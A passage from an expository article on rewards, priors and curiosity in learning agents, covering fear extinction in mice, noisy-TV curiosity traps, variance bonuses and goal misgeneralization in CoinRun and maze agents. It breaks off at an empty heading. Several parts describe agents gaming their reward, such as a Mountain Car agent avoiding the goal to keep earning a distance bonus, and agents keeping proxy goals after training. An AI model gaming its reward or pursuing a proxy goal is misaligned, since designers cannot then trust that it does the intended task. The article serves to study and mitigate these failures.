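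Research on people supports the same conclusion. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* (2020) reviews experiments since the 1970s, most of which paired some pictures with electric shocks. Pictures of snakes and spiders then produced larger bodily responses than pictures of flowers and mushrooms, and the responses to snakes faded more slowly after the shocks stopped. The pairing gives a picture a learned value because the picture predicts a shock. A strong prior that snakes are dangerous would also make that value fade slowly, so slow fading is not evidence of a fixed reward.

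### Which fears and tastes experience can change

Some innate fears do fade with experience. Untrained mice freeze or run for shelter when a dark shape expands overhead like an approaching predator. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022), researchers showed mice 24 such shapes at 40-second intervals, faint at first and then with increasing contrast. No attack followed. Unlike untrained mice, 59 mice trained this way failed to flee in 171 of 177 later trials. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) also reports that mice can lose and regain the response through learning.

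The mice probably changed a learned value, while the primary reward stayed the same. The shape itself is harmless and matters only because an attack may follow. On this reading, a mouse starts life with a high estimate of that danger and lowers it after harmless encounters, while injury remains as bad as ever. The behaviour alone can't rule out a change in the primary reward, in which the sight of the shape was itself unpleasant at first and became less so.

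Someone who falls ill after eating a mushroom and then avoids that kind has learned that it leads to illness, which was always unpleasant. This, too, is a change in a learned value. But suppose the person later found out that a virus had caused the illness. If the mushroom had lost its appeal only because it predicted illness, the person should want it again, but if its taste had become unpleasant in itself, they might not.

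*How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* (2023) describes experiments in which people learn that one cue predicts a shock and another does not. When an experimenter tells them that the cues have switched, their fear responses, as measured by skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size, can all reverse immediately.

Some fear responses follow verbal instructions less closely than others. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* (2020), experimenters told some participants that no more shocks would come, and their conditioned skin responses stopped immediately. But a day later, the instruction made no difference to how far participants' startle responses had recovered or how unpleasant they found the cues. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal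 cortex* (2016) found that instructions altered learning in the two brain regions named in its title but not in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The study used angry faces as cues and cites earlier work in which instructions had less effect on fears of such biologically relevant stimuli.

These are learned fears of cues that predict a shock, so a fear can outlast the information that should end it even when no fixed reward maintains it. The courier's stored estimate for the bridge was similar, since only further trips would lower it. Someone who still fears a snake after hearing that it is harmless may have a fixed dislike of snakes, or an estimate of danger that responds more to experience than to words. Repeated safe contact would help distinguish the two, because it should reduce the estimate but not the dislike. Persistence alone cannot distinguish them, because if researchers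 called every response that persisted a reward and every response that faded a belief, the claim that rewards outlast beliefs would be true by definition.

Contraception gives clearer evidence, because people who use it know that sex is unlikely to produce offspring and want it anyway. Rayo and Robson also point out that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods, and that birth rates fell as incomes rose. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the urge to put on fat before winter, which helped when starvation was a serious risk and now leads people to eat more than they know is good for them. By contrast, Rayo and Robson class money as something people want for what it buys, so it should lose its appeal if it no longer bought anything.

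The mice learned from experience because they expected an attack when the shape appeared, and none came. Eating sugar does not contradict an expectation in this way, because each mouthful gives pleasure whether or not the eater needs the energy. A person who learns that sugar is harmful can decide to eat less of it, but only if the expected harm outweighs the pleasure, which the new knowledge has not reduced.

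## Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

Unlike the pleasure of sugar, a curiosity reward depends on what the agent knows, so learning can change how much of it the agent receives. The designer adds it as a hint that whatever the agent cannot yet predict is worth visiting, which is useful when the agent has not found any other reward. Whether the reward ever goes away as the agent learns depends on how the designer measures what the agent cannot yet predict.

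The simplest measure is prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and each observation earns a bonus equal to its surprise:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The agent gets more reward for an observation the less likely its model predicted it to be, and none for an observation the model predicted with certainty. As the model improves, the agent gets less reward in familiar places and moves on.

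### Curious agents in games and in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on a bonus of this kind alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents saw no score and no signal that a game had ended. With the better of two screen encodings, they still outscored a randomly acting agent in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Each broken brick made a less familiar pattern, while losing brought back an opening screen it could predict well. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and progress often coincide in games because designers arrange them that way. In games where progress doesn't bring novelty, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

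Burda and colleagues saw a more serious limit in environments with random events. Even a perfect model cannot predict a random event, so the average bonus never falls below the event's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. An agent may then prefer the most random thing it can find, such as a television that changes channels unpredictably. This effect had not appeared in the games, so they built a test for it.

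The researchers tested the agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. It started in the room farthest from the goal and received 1 point only for reaching it. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with the bonus it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough. The television was therefore a strong distraction, but not the inescapable trap that some later retellings describe. Once these agents had found the goal, the point for reaching it could also draw them away from the television.

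The problem is almost as old as artificial curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One used prediction error as the reward, and the other proposed the first remedy, rewarding the agent when its prediction errors shrink over time.

### A reward for avoiding surprise

A designer can also give the opposite hint, that unpredictable situations are dangerous. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) gives an agent a reward of log p(s) for entering state s, where p is a model of the states it has visited so far in the episode, so familiar states score higher than strange ones. The agent can raise its score by seeking predictable places or by making its surroundings more predictable, as a robot would by building a shelter against changing weather.

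This worked in environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. Without any reward for the task, agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward may have a trivial solution in a static environment. Lidayan and colleagues, citing work by Nicholas Rhinehart and others, describe that solution as staring at a wall instead of exploring.

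More experience makes the wall more attractive. Suppose the agent's model starts by treating ten possible views as equally likely, then adds one to a view's count each time it sees that view. The reward for its first look at the wall is log(1/10) = −2.30. After ten looks, the reward for another is −0.60, and after 1,000 looks it is −0.009. By then, the reward for the first sight of anything else has fallen to −6.9. The agent's beliefs about the wall are accurate, and as they become more accurate, the initial loss in reward from turning away grows.

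Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi with a penalty for surprise. The penalty is useful if it keeps the taxi away from erratic drivers. But if the designer's measure of surprise includes the changing advertisements in Times Square, the taxi will make pointless detours around a safe and popular destination.

### What a coin on a screen earns

A simple version of the noisy television shows which curiosity bonuses fade. Whenever the agent presses a button, a screen shows the result of a fair coin flip. The agent does not know that the coin is fair and starts with the prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate of heads as equally likely. Suppose exactly half of the first n flips come up heads.

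The agent predicts heads with probability 0.5 and the result is 1 or 0, so its squared error is 0.25 on every flip. The posterior variance of the coin's rate after n flips is 1/(4(n + 3)), which shrinks as n grows. The other bonuses in the table are a visit count and the information the agent expects to gain about the rate from the next flip.

| Bonus for the next flip | After 10 flips | After 100 flips | After 1,000 flips |
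|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Posterior variance | 0.019 | 0.0024 | 0.00025 |
| Visit count, 1/√n | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Expected information gain (natural units) | 0.040 | 0.0049 | 0.0005 |

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a bonus based on learning progress, uses the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance, so more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. In the coin example, the expected squared error of 0.25 is the sum of the two. The epistemic share is 1/(n + 3), which is a third before the first flip, 8 per cent after ten flips and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. The prediction-error bonus rewards the whole sum, so it stays the same even when the agent has almost nothing left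 to learn.

A visit-count bonus shrinks only if the agent returns to things it counts as the same. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a television with infinitely many channels, where every picture is new and earns the full first-visit bonus. Information gain has a different weakness, because it measures how much the agent learns but not whether the knowledge is useful. The agent gives up the coin only because it has learned the coin's rate. If the screen showed a new coin with a different bias every hundred flips, the agent would always have more to learn.

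Bonuses based on the posterior also shrink as the agent becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. The bandit agent whose hypotheses left out the true rate soon became almost certain of a wrong one. Its posterior variance, and any bonus based on it, would have fallen almost to zero.

Exact counts or posteriors are rarely practical in large environments. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) offers a substitute that became popular. A neural network is given random weights that never change, and a second network is trained to reproduce the first one's output for whatever the agent currently sees. The bonus is the second network's error. The first network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the target contains no randomness and the error falls as pictures become familiar. On the coin screen, the bonus for both faces would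 soon be small.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, agents given only this bonus found more than half the rooms. When the researchers also rewarded agents for the game's score, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. For the agents without the score, the bonus faded. They scored points while the game's objects were new to them but had no incentive to keep using the objects once doing so became repetitive, so their scores were not consistently high.

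For some purposes the bonus fades too completely. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) counts it as a serious drawback that the bonus disappears once the second network has adapted well enough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the rate of fading is not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns. The way Burda and colleagues scale the bonus can also offset the fading. They divide it by a running estimate of how much its totals vary, to keep it at a consistent size, so if every bonus halved and the estimate kept up, the agent would receive as much as before.

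*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes rewarding epistemic variance and subtracting a penalty that grows with aleatoric variance, which makes noise unattractive rather than merely uninteresting. It waives the penalty where the agent would soon reach something it could learn from. On an isolated coin screen, the reward would fade, but the penalty would remain for as long as the coin stayed random. The agent would have a lasting reason to avoid the screen, which brings back some of the risk of the surprise penalty, though the waiver limits that risk.

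### A bonus computed from the posterior

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, designed a fading bonus with a guarantee. Their agent keeps a full Bayesian posterior over possible environments, but planning through all its possible future beliefs would take too much computation. It therefore plans in a single averaged environment, as if its beliefs would never change, and updates them only after acting. Such a planner sees no benefit in gathering information. The bonus makes up for this:

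bonus(s, a) = β_R · σ_R(s, a) + β_P · √( Σ σ²_P(s′ | s, a) ), summed over the next states s′.

Here σ_R is the posterior standard deviation of the average reward for action a in state s, and σ²_P is the posterior variance of the probability of moving to s′. The designer chooses the two constants β. Both σ terms measure uncertainty about the average reward and the transition probabilities, so they tend towards zero as the agent learns, however random the environment is.

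For the coin, heads and tails are the two next states, and with β_P at 1 the bonus is √(0.5/(n + 3)), which is 0.20 after ten flips, 0.07 after 100 and 0.02 after 1,000. If the agent could earn a known 0.05 per step elsewhere, it would leave the screen after about 200 flips, whereas the prediction-error bonus of 0.25 would keep it there forever. With β_P at 10, the variance bonus would keep the agent there for about 20,000 flips, because the time grows with the square of β_P. The designer's choice of β_P therefore determines how long the bonus affects the agent's behavior, as the chosen strength of a prior does for the prior.

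Sorg and colleagues use variance because of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far from its mean. If X has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P( |X − μ| ≥ η ) ≤ σ²/η².

A large enough multiple of the standard deviation is therefore at least as large as the likely error in the averaged environment. An agent that adds this multiple to its rewards will, with high probability, overestimate what it can achieve. This optimism keeps it from overlooking a good option, as an optimistic prior did in the bandit.

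Let C(s, a) be the number of times the agent has to try action a in state s before the bonus there falls below a small threshold. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the best possible value on all but

O( [Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²)] · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps, where the sum covers all pairs of states and actions. The number of poor steps therefore depends on how quickly the posterior narrows. If the agent knows that its environment is deterministic, one trial of each action in each state is enough. If it has a separate, uninformative prior for each pair, the bonus falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many trials. (The theorem covers a slightly simplified agent, and assumes that experience with one pair never increases the number of trials another pair needs.)

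The variance bonus's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2016, contrasts this with an earlier 1/n bonus, which more quickly gets close to the best Bayesian policy. The difference matters because the best Bayesian policy may never explore, as in the caterpillar example, while an agent with the variance bonus explores more than its prior alone would justify.

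But the theorem also assumes that the true environment is drawn at random from the agent's prior, so it does not cover a false hint. The bonus helps less when the false prior is more concentrated. In the bandit, the pessimistic prior Beta(4, 16) has a standard deviation of 0.087, so a greedy agent that estimates arm B's reward at 0.2 and knows that arm A's is 0.5 will try B only if β_R exceeds 3.4. If the hint were ten times as strong, Beta(40, 160), β_R would have to exceed 10.6.

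Sorg and colleagues tested the bonus on two problems. In the first, Chain, one action moves the agent along a row of five positions and gives a reward only at the far end. The other returns it to the start and immediately gives a reward one fifth as large. One time in five, each action has the other's effect. With an uninformative prior, the agent with the variance bonus collected an average total reward of 3,465 over its first 1,000 steps, compared with 3,078 for the same planner without a bonus and 3,677 for the best policy. Bonuses of 1/√n and 1/n did about as well, at 3,462 and 3,430. With priors that described the environment's structure, the task was so easy that most of the methods scored about the same.

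The second problem, Hunt the Wumpus, rewards reasoning from clues. A monster waits somewhere in a cave of four by four squares, and each square may also hold a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench next to the monster and feels a breeze next to a pit, but cannot tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow and one life. Killing the monster earns 1 point, and each other step costs 0.01. The researchers gave every agent the correct prior and averaged the results over 500 caves:

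| Agent | Average score per cave |
|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 0.508 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 0.293 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 0.291 |
| No bonus | 0.266 |

The variance bonus takes into account what a breeze on one square implies about its neighbours, whereas the 1/√n bonus, which is based on visit counts, falls only for the exact action the agent has tried. When Sorg and colleagues made the 1/√n bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that gave it no information, such as turning in circles.

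The agent with the variance bonus also wasted some effort, occasionally continuing to locate pits after it had worked out where the monster was. The bonus rewards reducing uncertainty even when the answer no longer matters. Unlike the courier's bonus for the bridge, this one stops once the agent knows where the pits are.

### Bonuses as corrections to mistaken estimates

Lidayan and colleagues treat every kind of bonus as a correction to an agent's estimates. They start from a formula for how much value a learning agent loses compared with a Bayes-optimal one. The loss at each step of the agent's actual path is the true value of the best action minus that of the action it chose, and the total is the discounted sum of these losses. A bonus can help or hinder, depending on whether it pushes the agent's estimates towards better or worse choices.

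They divide the value of a situation into two parts. Let V\*(s, h) be the value, to a Bayes-optimal agent, of being in state s with the history h behind it, and let h₀ be the empty history. Then

V\*(s, h) = [ V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀) ] + V\*(s, h₀).

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can do because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is how good the state would be for an agent that had learned nothing. Curiosity bonuses stand in for the value of information, and a reward for being near a goal stands in for the value of opportunity. The surprise penalty also concerns opportunity, since it lowers the agent's estimate of how good risky places are.

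Suppose each meal on the caterpillar's weed is worth 21 points, moving between the plants loses it 5, and there is a 0.1 chance that every meal on the bush is worth 150. At a discount rate of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Trying the bush is worth 600 if the caterpillar will act on what it finds. But a caterpillar that plans as if its beliefs would never change estimates that tasting the bush once and returning to the weed is worth only about 365, so it stays put. A one-off bonus of 60 points for tasting the bush would be just enough to make it go. The bonus corrects a planning mistake, so it is no longer needed after the first taste.

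The television attracts an agent because prediction error is a poor measure of the value of information. Watching may add new pictures to the agent's history, but if they cannot help it get more reward, the term in brackets stays at zero.

### Shaping on the agent's whole history

Potential-based bonuses cancel out because each is the change in a score. Lidayan and colleagues let the score depend on everything the agent has experienced:

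F(h_t) = γ·φ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

They prove that such a bonus never changes which learning strategy is best, and that no other kind of bonus guarantees this in every environment. The result applies when an outer process trains the learner itself, as in their ten-pull bandit.

An ordinary agent needs a further condition, because it chooses a policy for one episode at a time while its history continues. At the end of an episode, the sum still includes a term that depends on the latest value of φ, which a policy could exploit. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if φ has an upper limit and never decreases. Such a φ must level off, so beyond some point in training it can rise by less than ε. A policy that maximizes the total with bonuses is then within ε of the best policy without them. The theorem gives no limit on how long training takes to reach that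 point, and its proof assumes episodes of equal length or a final bonus that makes up for an early end.

They illustrate the condition with 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points per pull. The score φ is the number of different levers tried, and γ is 0.9. Until the agent has tried them all, the bonus is 0.9 points higher for pulling an untried lever than for repeating one. After that, the bonus is −10 for every pull, so it no longer affects the choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers and still settled on the one that gives points.

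For comparison, the researchers gave other agents a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls. These agents kept switching between the paying lever and others. With natural logarithms, an agent that cycles through ten levers, including the paying one, averages 1 point in pay and 23 in bonus per pull. An agent that always pulls the paying lever averages 10 in pay and no bonus.

One version of the noisy television has eight states, with the start at one end and a reward at the other. In two states near the start, a "watch TV" action moves the agent to one of those two states at random. The agent's model learns all the other transitions after seeing each one once, but it wrongly predicts the result of watching TV half the time. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch television and collected almost none of the real reward.

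Lidayan and colleagues then rewrote the bonus as two scores. One was higher in unfamiliar states and depended only on the current state, so it cancelled out as usual. The other was the best accuracy the agent's model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, which watching television could not raise indefinitely. Over 20 runs, agents with the rewritten bonus found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus and did not get stuck. The demonstration was small and the researchers chose the familiarity scores by hand, so it tests the principle more than its usefulness in large environments.

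They also tested Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley has to climb the far slope but must first build momentum by driving up the near one. Each step costs 1 point, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. The researchers tried three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

- A direct reward for distance took the car farther up the slopes early in training, but the agent eventually learned to avoid the goal. The reward was four times the distance, so at any distance above 0.25 it outweighed the cost of a step, and reaching the goal would have ended the income.
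- An ordinary potential based on distance preserved the best policy but did not speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this was because the car loses the bonus whenever it rolls back, as it must to build momentum.
- A history-based potential, the greatest distance reached so far (smoothed over time), did not penalize rolling back. The agent reached the goal sooner and kept doing so.

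A score that never decreases also has a drawback in a changing environment. If a different lever became the one that gave the reward after the agent had tried all 100, the bonus would give the agent no reason to search again. Likewise, a courier that had satisfied its curiosity about the bridge would have no reason to check whether the roadworks were over. Sorg mentions a reward that Richard Sutton designed in 1990 for an agent that assumed a constant environment. The reward changed over time so that the agent would keep exploring an environment that was not constant. An agent whose prior allows for change could rely on the variance bonus alone. The longer it stayed away from the bridge, the less sure it would be of the delay there, and the larger the bonus would be for going back to check.

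## Game and maze agents that keep the wrong goal after training

The courier and the bicycle went wrong because their designers made a mistake in the reward. An agent can also keep pursuing the wrong goal after training on a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin.

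### The coin at the end of the level

The agent was a neural network that saw only the picture on the screen. It started at the left end of each level and received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still avoided monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level.

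An agent can collect many coins without seeking them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A character that simply kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one of their levels, it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with one that treated the coin as invisible, and found that the trained agent missed the coin less often. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced their agent.

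When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much less likely to run past it in the test, and higher percentages helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

Correcting an agent in a maze took more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer reliably led to the cheese.

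In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and received a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Unlike the agents in Zheng's Key-Box world, this agent learned to pursue keys without ever receiving a reward for one.

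### A correct reward that left the goal open

The courier still earned the most agent reward by crossing the bridge, because the bonus continued after the roadworks began. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, however, earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent with a badly specified reward scores well on that reward while behaving in an unintended way, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

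Outside an experiment, there is often no reward after training. The designer uses the reward to adjust the network's parameters, the millions of numbers that turn a picture into an action, and then deploys the network with those parameters fixed. Any goal the agent has is in those parameters. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. Like the bandit's accurate and faulty counters, they were hypotheses that the data could not distinguish.

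The agent learned the wrong goal because its training levels held no evidence against it. In the test levels, each coin the agent ran past was a reward it could have had, but this evidence did not change the goal because the agent's parameters were now fixed. The network also had no memory of earlier screens, so the agent could not adjust even within a level.

If training had continued with the original reward, that reward would have favoured going back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tested something close to this. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. An algorithm compared what the agent saw there with its training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting coins and one for reaching the end. A person chose the one for coins, and the agent trained on that reward for another 100,000 steps. It then got the coin in 71.70 per cent of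 test levels. Without the person's choice, an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42 per cent. The company that ran the test owns the algorithm, and the test covers only one game, but it shows that further training can correct the wrong goal when the reward counts against that goal.

CoinRun is almost the reverse of the courier's case, because the reward could have corrected the agent and the goal that persisted was one the agent had learned.

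A tendency to run right may not be enough to count as a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path, namely that it was trying to reach a particular place or that it was following a fixed table of responses with no aim. They calculate the probability of the path under each explanation, then use Bayes' rule to get a posterior. They tried the test on artificial paths in a small grid world. The posterior probability of the goal explanation was 0.9999 for paths that led to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the evidence is the agent's behaviour under different conditions.

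One experiment by Langosco and colleagues showed that the trained network did not contain a single consistent goal. The training method, PPO, jointly trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values.

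### Inductive bias as a prior over goals

If two goals earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well. This bias acts as an implicit prior over goals. Langosco and colleagues expect it to favour proxy goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that the agent can reach more often, just as it could reach keys more often than it could open chests.

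This explanation can become circular, because the main evidence that "go right" was easier to learn is that the agent learned it. Finding out which features a bias favours also takes careful work. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which looked like a preference for colour over shape.

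Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. A computer image stores red, green and blue as separate channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green channel, but a yellow gem does. An agent that relied on the green channel would seem to prefer yellow to red, although it had learned nothing about yellow itself.

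Which colour channel an agent favoured was arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training levels. When offered a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Agents' preferences between these lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channels explain much of the apparent colour preference but not all of it. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one both remained highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

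The training was therefore consistent with several goals, and which one an agent learned depended on chance. Some of that randomness may have come from the starting parameters. If so, they can have a lasting effect on the goal even though training changes them, because nothing in the training favours one channel over another.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a measure of simplicity that does not depend on knowing which goal won. They treat training as if it were Bayesian updating over all possible settings w of the network's parameters. After n episodes, the weight on a setting is proportional to

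φ(w) · exp( −n · G(w) ).

Here φ is the prior over settings and G is the estimated regret, which is how far the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible return. The reward enters through the regret, which takes the place of the evidence in Bayes' rule.

Many parameter settings can produce the same policy. The total weight of a policy and its near neighbours is approximately exp(−(n·G + λ·ln n)), where n is the amount of training data, G is the policy's regret, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The coefficient is low if many settings perform nearly the same and high if the parameters have to be set precisely. A simple policy with some regret can therefore outweigh a complex policy with none until n becomes large enough.

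Suppose a mouse can learn to go to the corner or to the cheese. Going to the cheese has no regret, but its λ is higher by 10 (an invented figure). Going to the corner loses 1 point whenever the cheese is elsewhere, which happens in a share α of episodes. The cheese policy then has more weight once

n · α > 10 · ln n.

| Share of episodes with the cheese elsewhere | Episodes before the cheese policy has more weight |
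|---|---|
| 10% | about 650 |
| 1% | about 9,100 |
| 0.1% | about 117,000 |
| 0 | never |

In the last row, more training makes the wrong goal more likely. The odds in favour of the corner grow in proportion to n¹⁰, so each doubling of n multiplies them by about 1,000. This differs from the bandit's faulty counter, where more data left the odds unchanged. The odds grow here because the posterior concentrates on settings with lower regret as n increases, and the simpler policy has more such settings.

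Elliott and colleagues tested the order of events in a small maze. The cheese lay in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability, then to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could on the way, and finally to go directly to the cheese. At each change the regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. Going to the corner was only a stage in training, since the cheese was often somewhere else. The experiment confirms the general pattern in one simple maze, but ordinary training is not Bayesian updating, and the result does not confirm the figures that a Bayesian formula would give for a larger network.

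### Training on the situations that tell two goals apart

The table suggests that an agent may keep a proxy goal even if training contains rare evidence against it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this without assuming anything about inductive bias. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. In a non-distinguishing level, every way of pursuing the proxy goal perfectly is also best for the intended goal.

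The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes expected return over a fixed mix of levels. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, this policy loses more than β·C of the intended reward in deployment.

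A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. If 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, its average loss in training is at most 0.01, so a training process with a margin of 0.02 could stop at this policy. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy will lose more than 0.5 per level. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but its likelihood depends on which of the acceptable policies the network tends to learn.

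The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. An imagined adversary chooses the levels where the agent's policy has the greatest regret, and training tries to minimize that regret. Any policy within ε of the best by this standard loses at most ε after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

In the proof, the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has zero regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any levels the adversary chooses. The adversary could have chosen exactly the levels that occur in deployment, so regret there is also at most ε. An adversary that looked for low returns instead of high regret would not give the same protection, because it could pick levels in which no policy does well and which teach the agent nothing about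 the goal.

The theorem requires that the adversary be able to choose any of the deployment levels and that the reward be correct in all of them. If the designer's mistaken hint, a bonus for crossing the bridge, were part of the courier's reward, the adversary would look for mornings when the courier failed to earn it, and training would make the courier cross the bridge more reliably.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and for comparison also trained agents on no distinguishing levels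 and on only distinguishing levels.

With ordinary training on a random mix of levels, agents learned the wrong goal until levels that distinguish it from the intended goal made up about 10 per cent of the mix in the corner and key worlds, and about 1 per cent in the dish world. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had been enough to help greatly, so no single share is safe in every environment.

To approximate the adversary, the researchers used two existing methods. One estimates the agent's regret in each level it samples and keeps a store of those with the highest regret for further training. The other does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels accumulate in the store. When 1 per cent of levels in the corner world were distinguishing levels, every version of both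 methods produced agents that went to the cheese, while ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner.

The methods worked better when they estimated regret accurately. The researchers first gave them the exact best return for each level, which a program can calculate in such simple worlds. The method that edits levels then produced the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In practice the best return is usually unknown, so the methods have to use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. Agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so their regret there looked small.

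When training contained no distinguishing levels, only the editing method could prevent the wrong goal, and only if its edits could create such levels. It did so when the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese out of the corner. Developers still have to make distinguishing levels possible, either in the original mix or through edits, but they don't have to know in advance which proxy goal the agent would otherwise learn.

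### Goals that survive a second round of training

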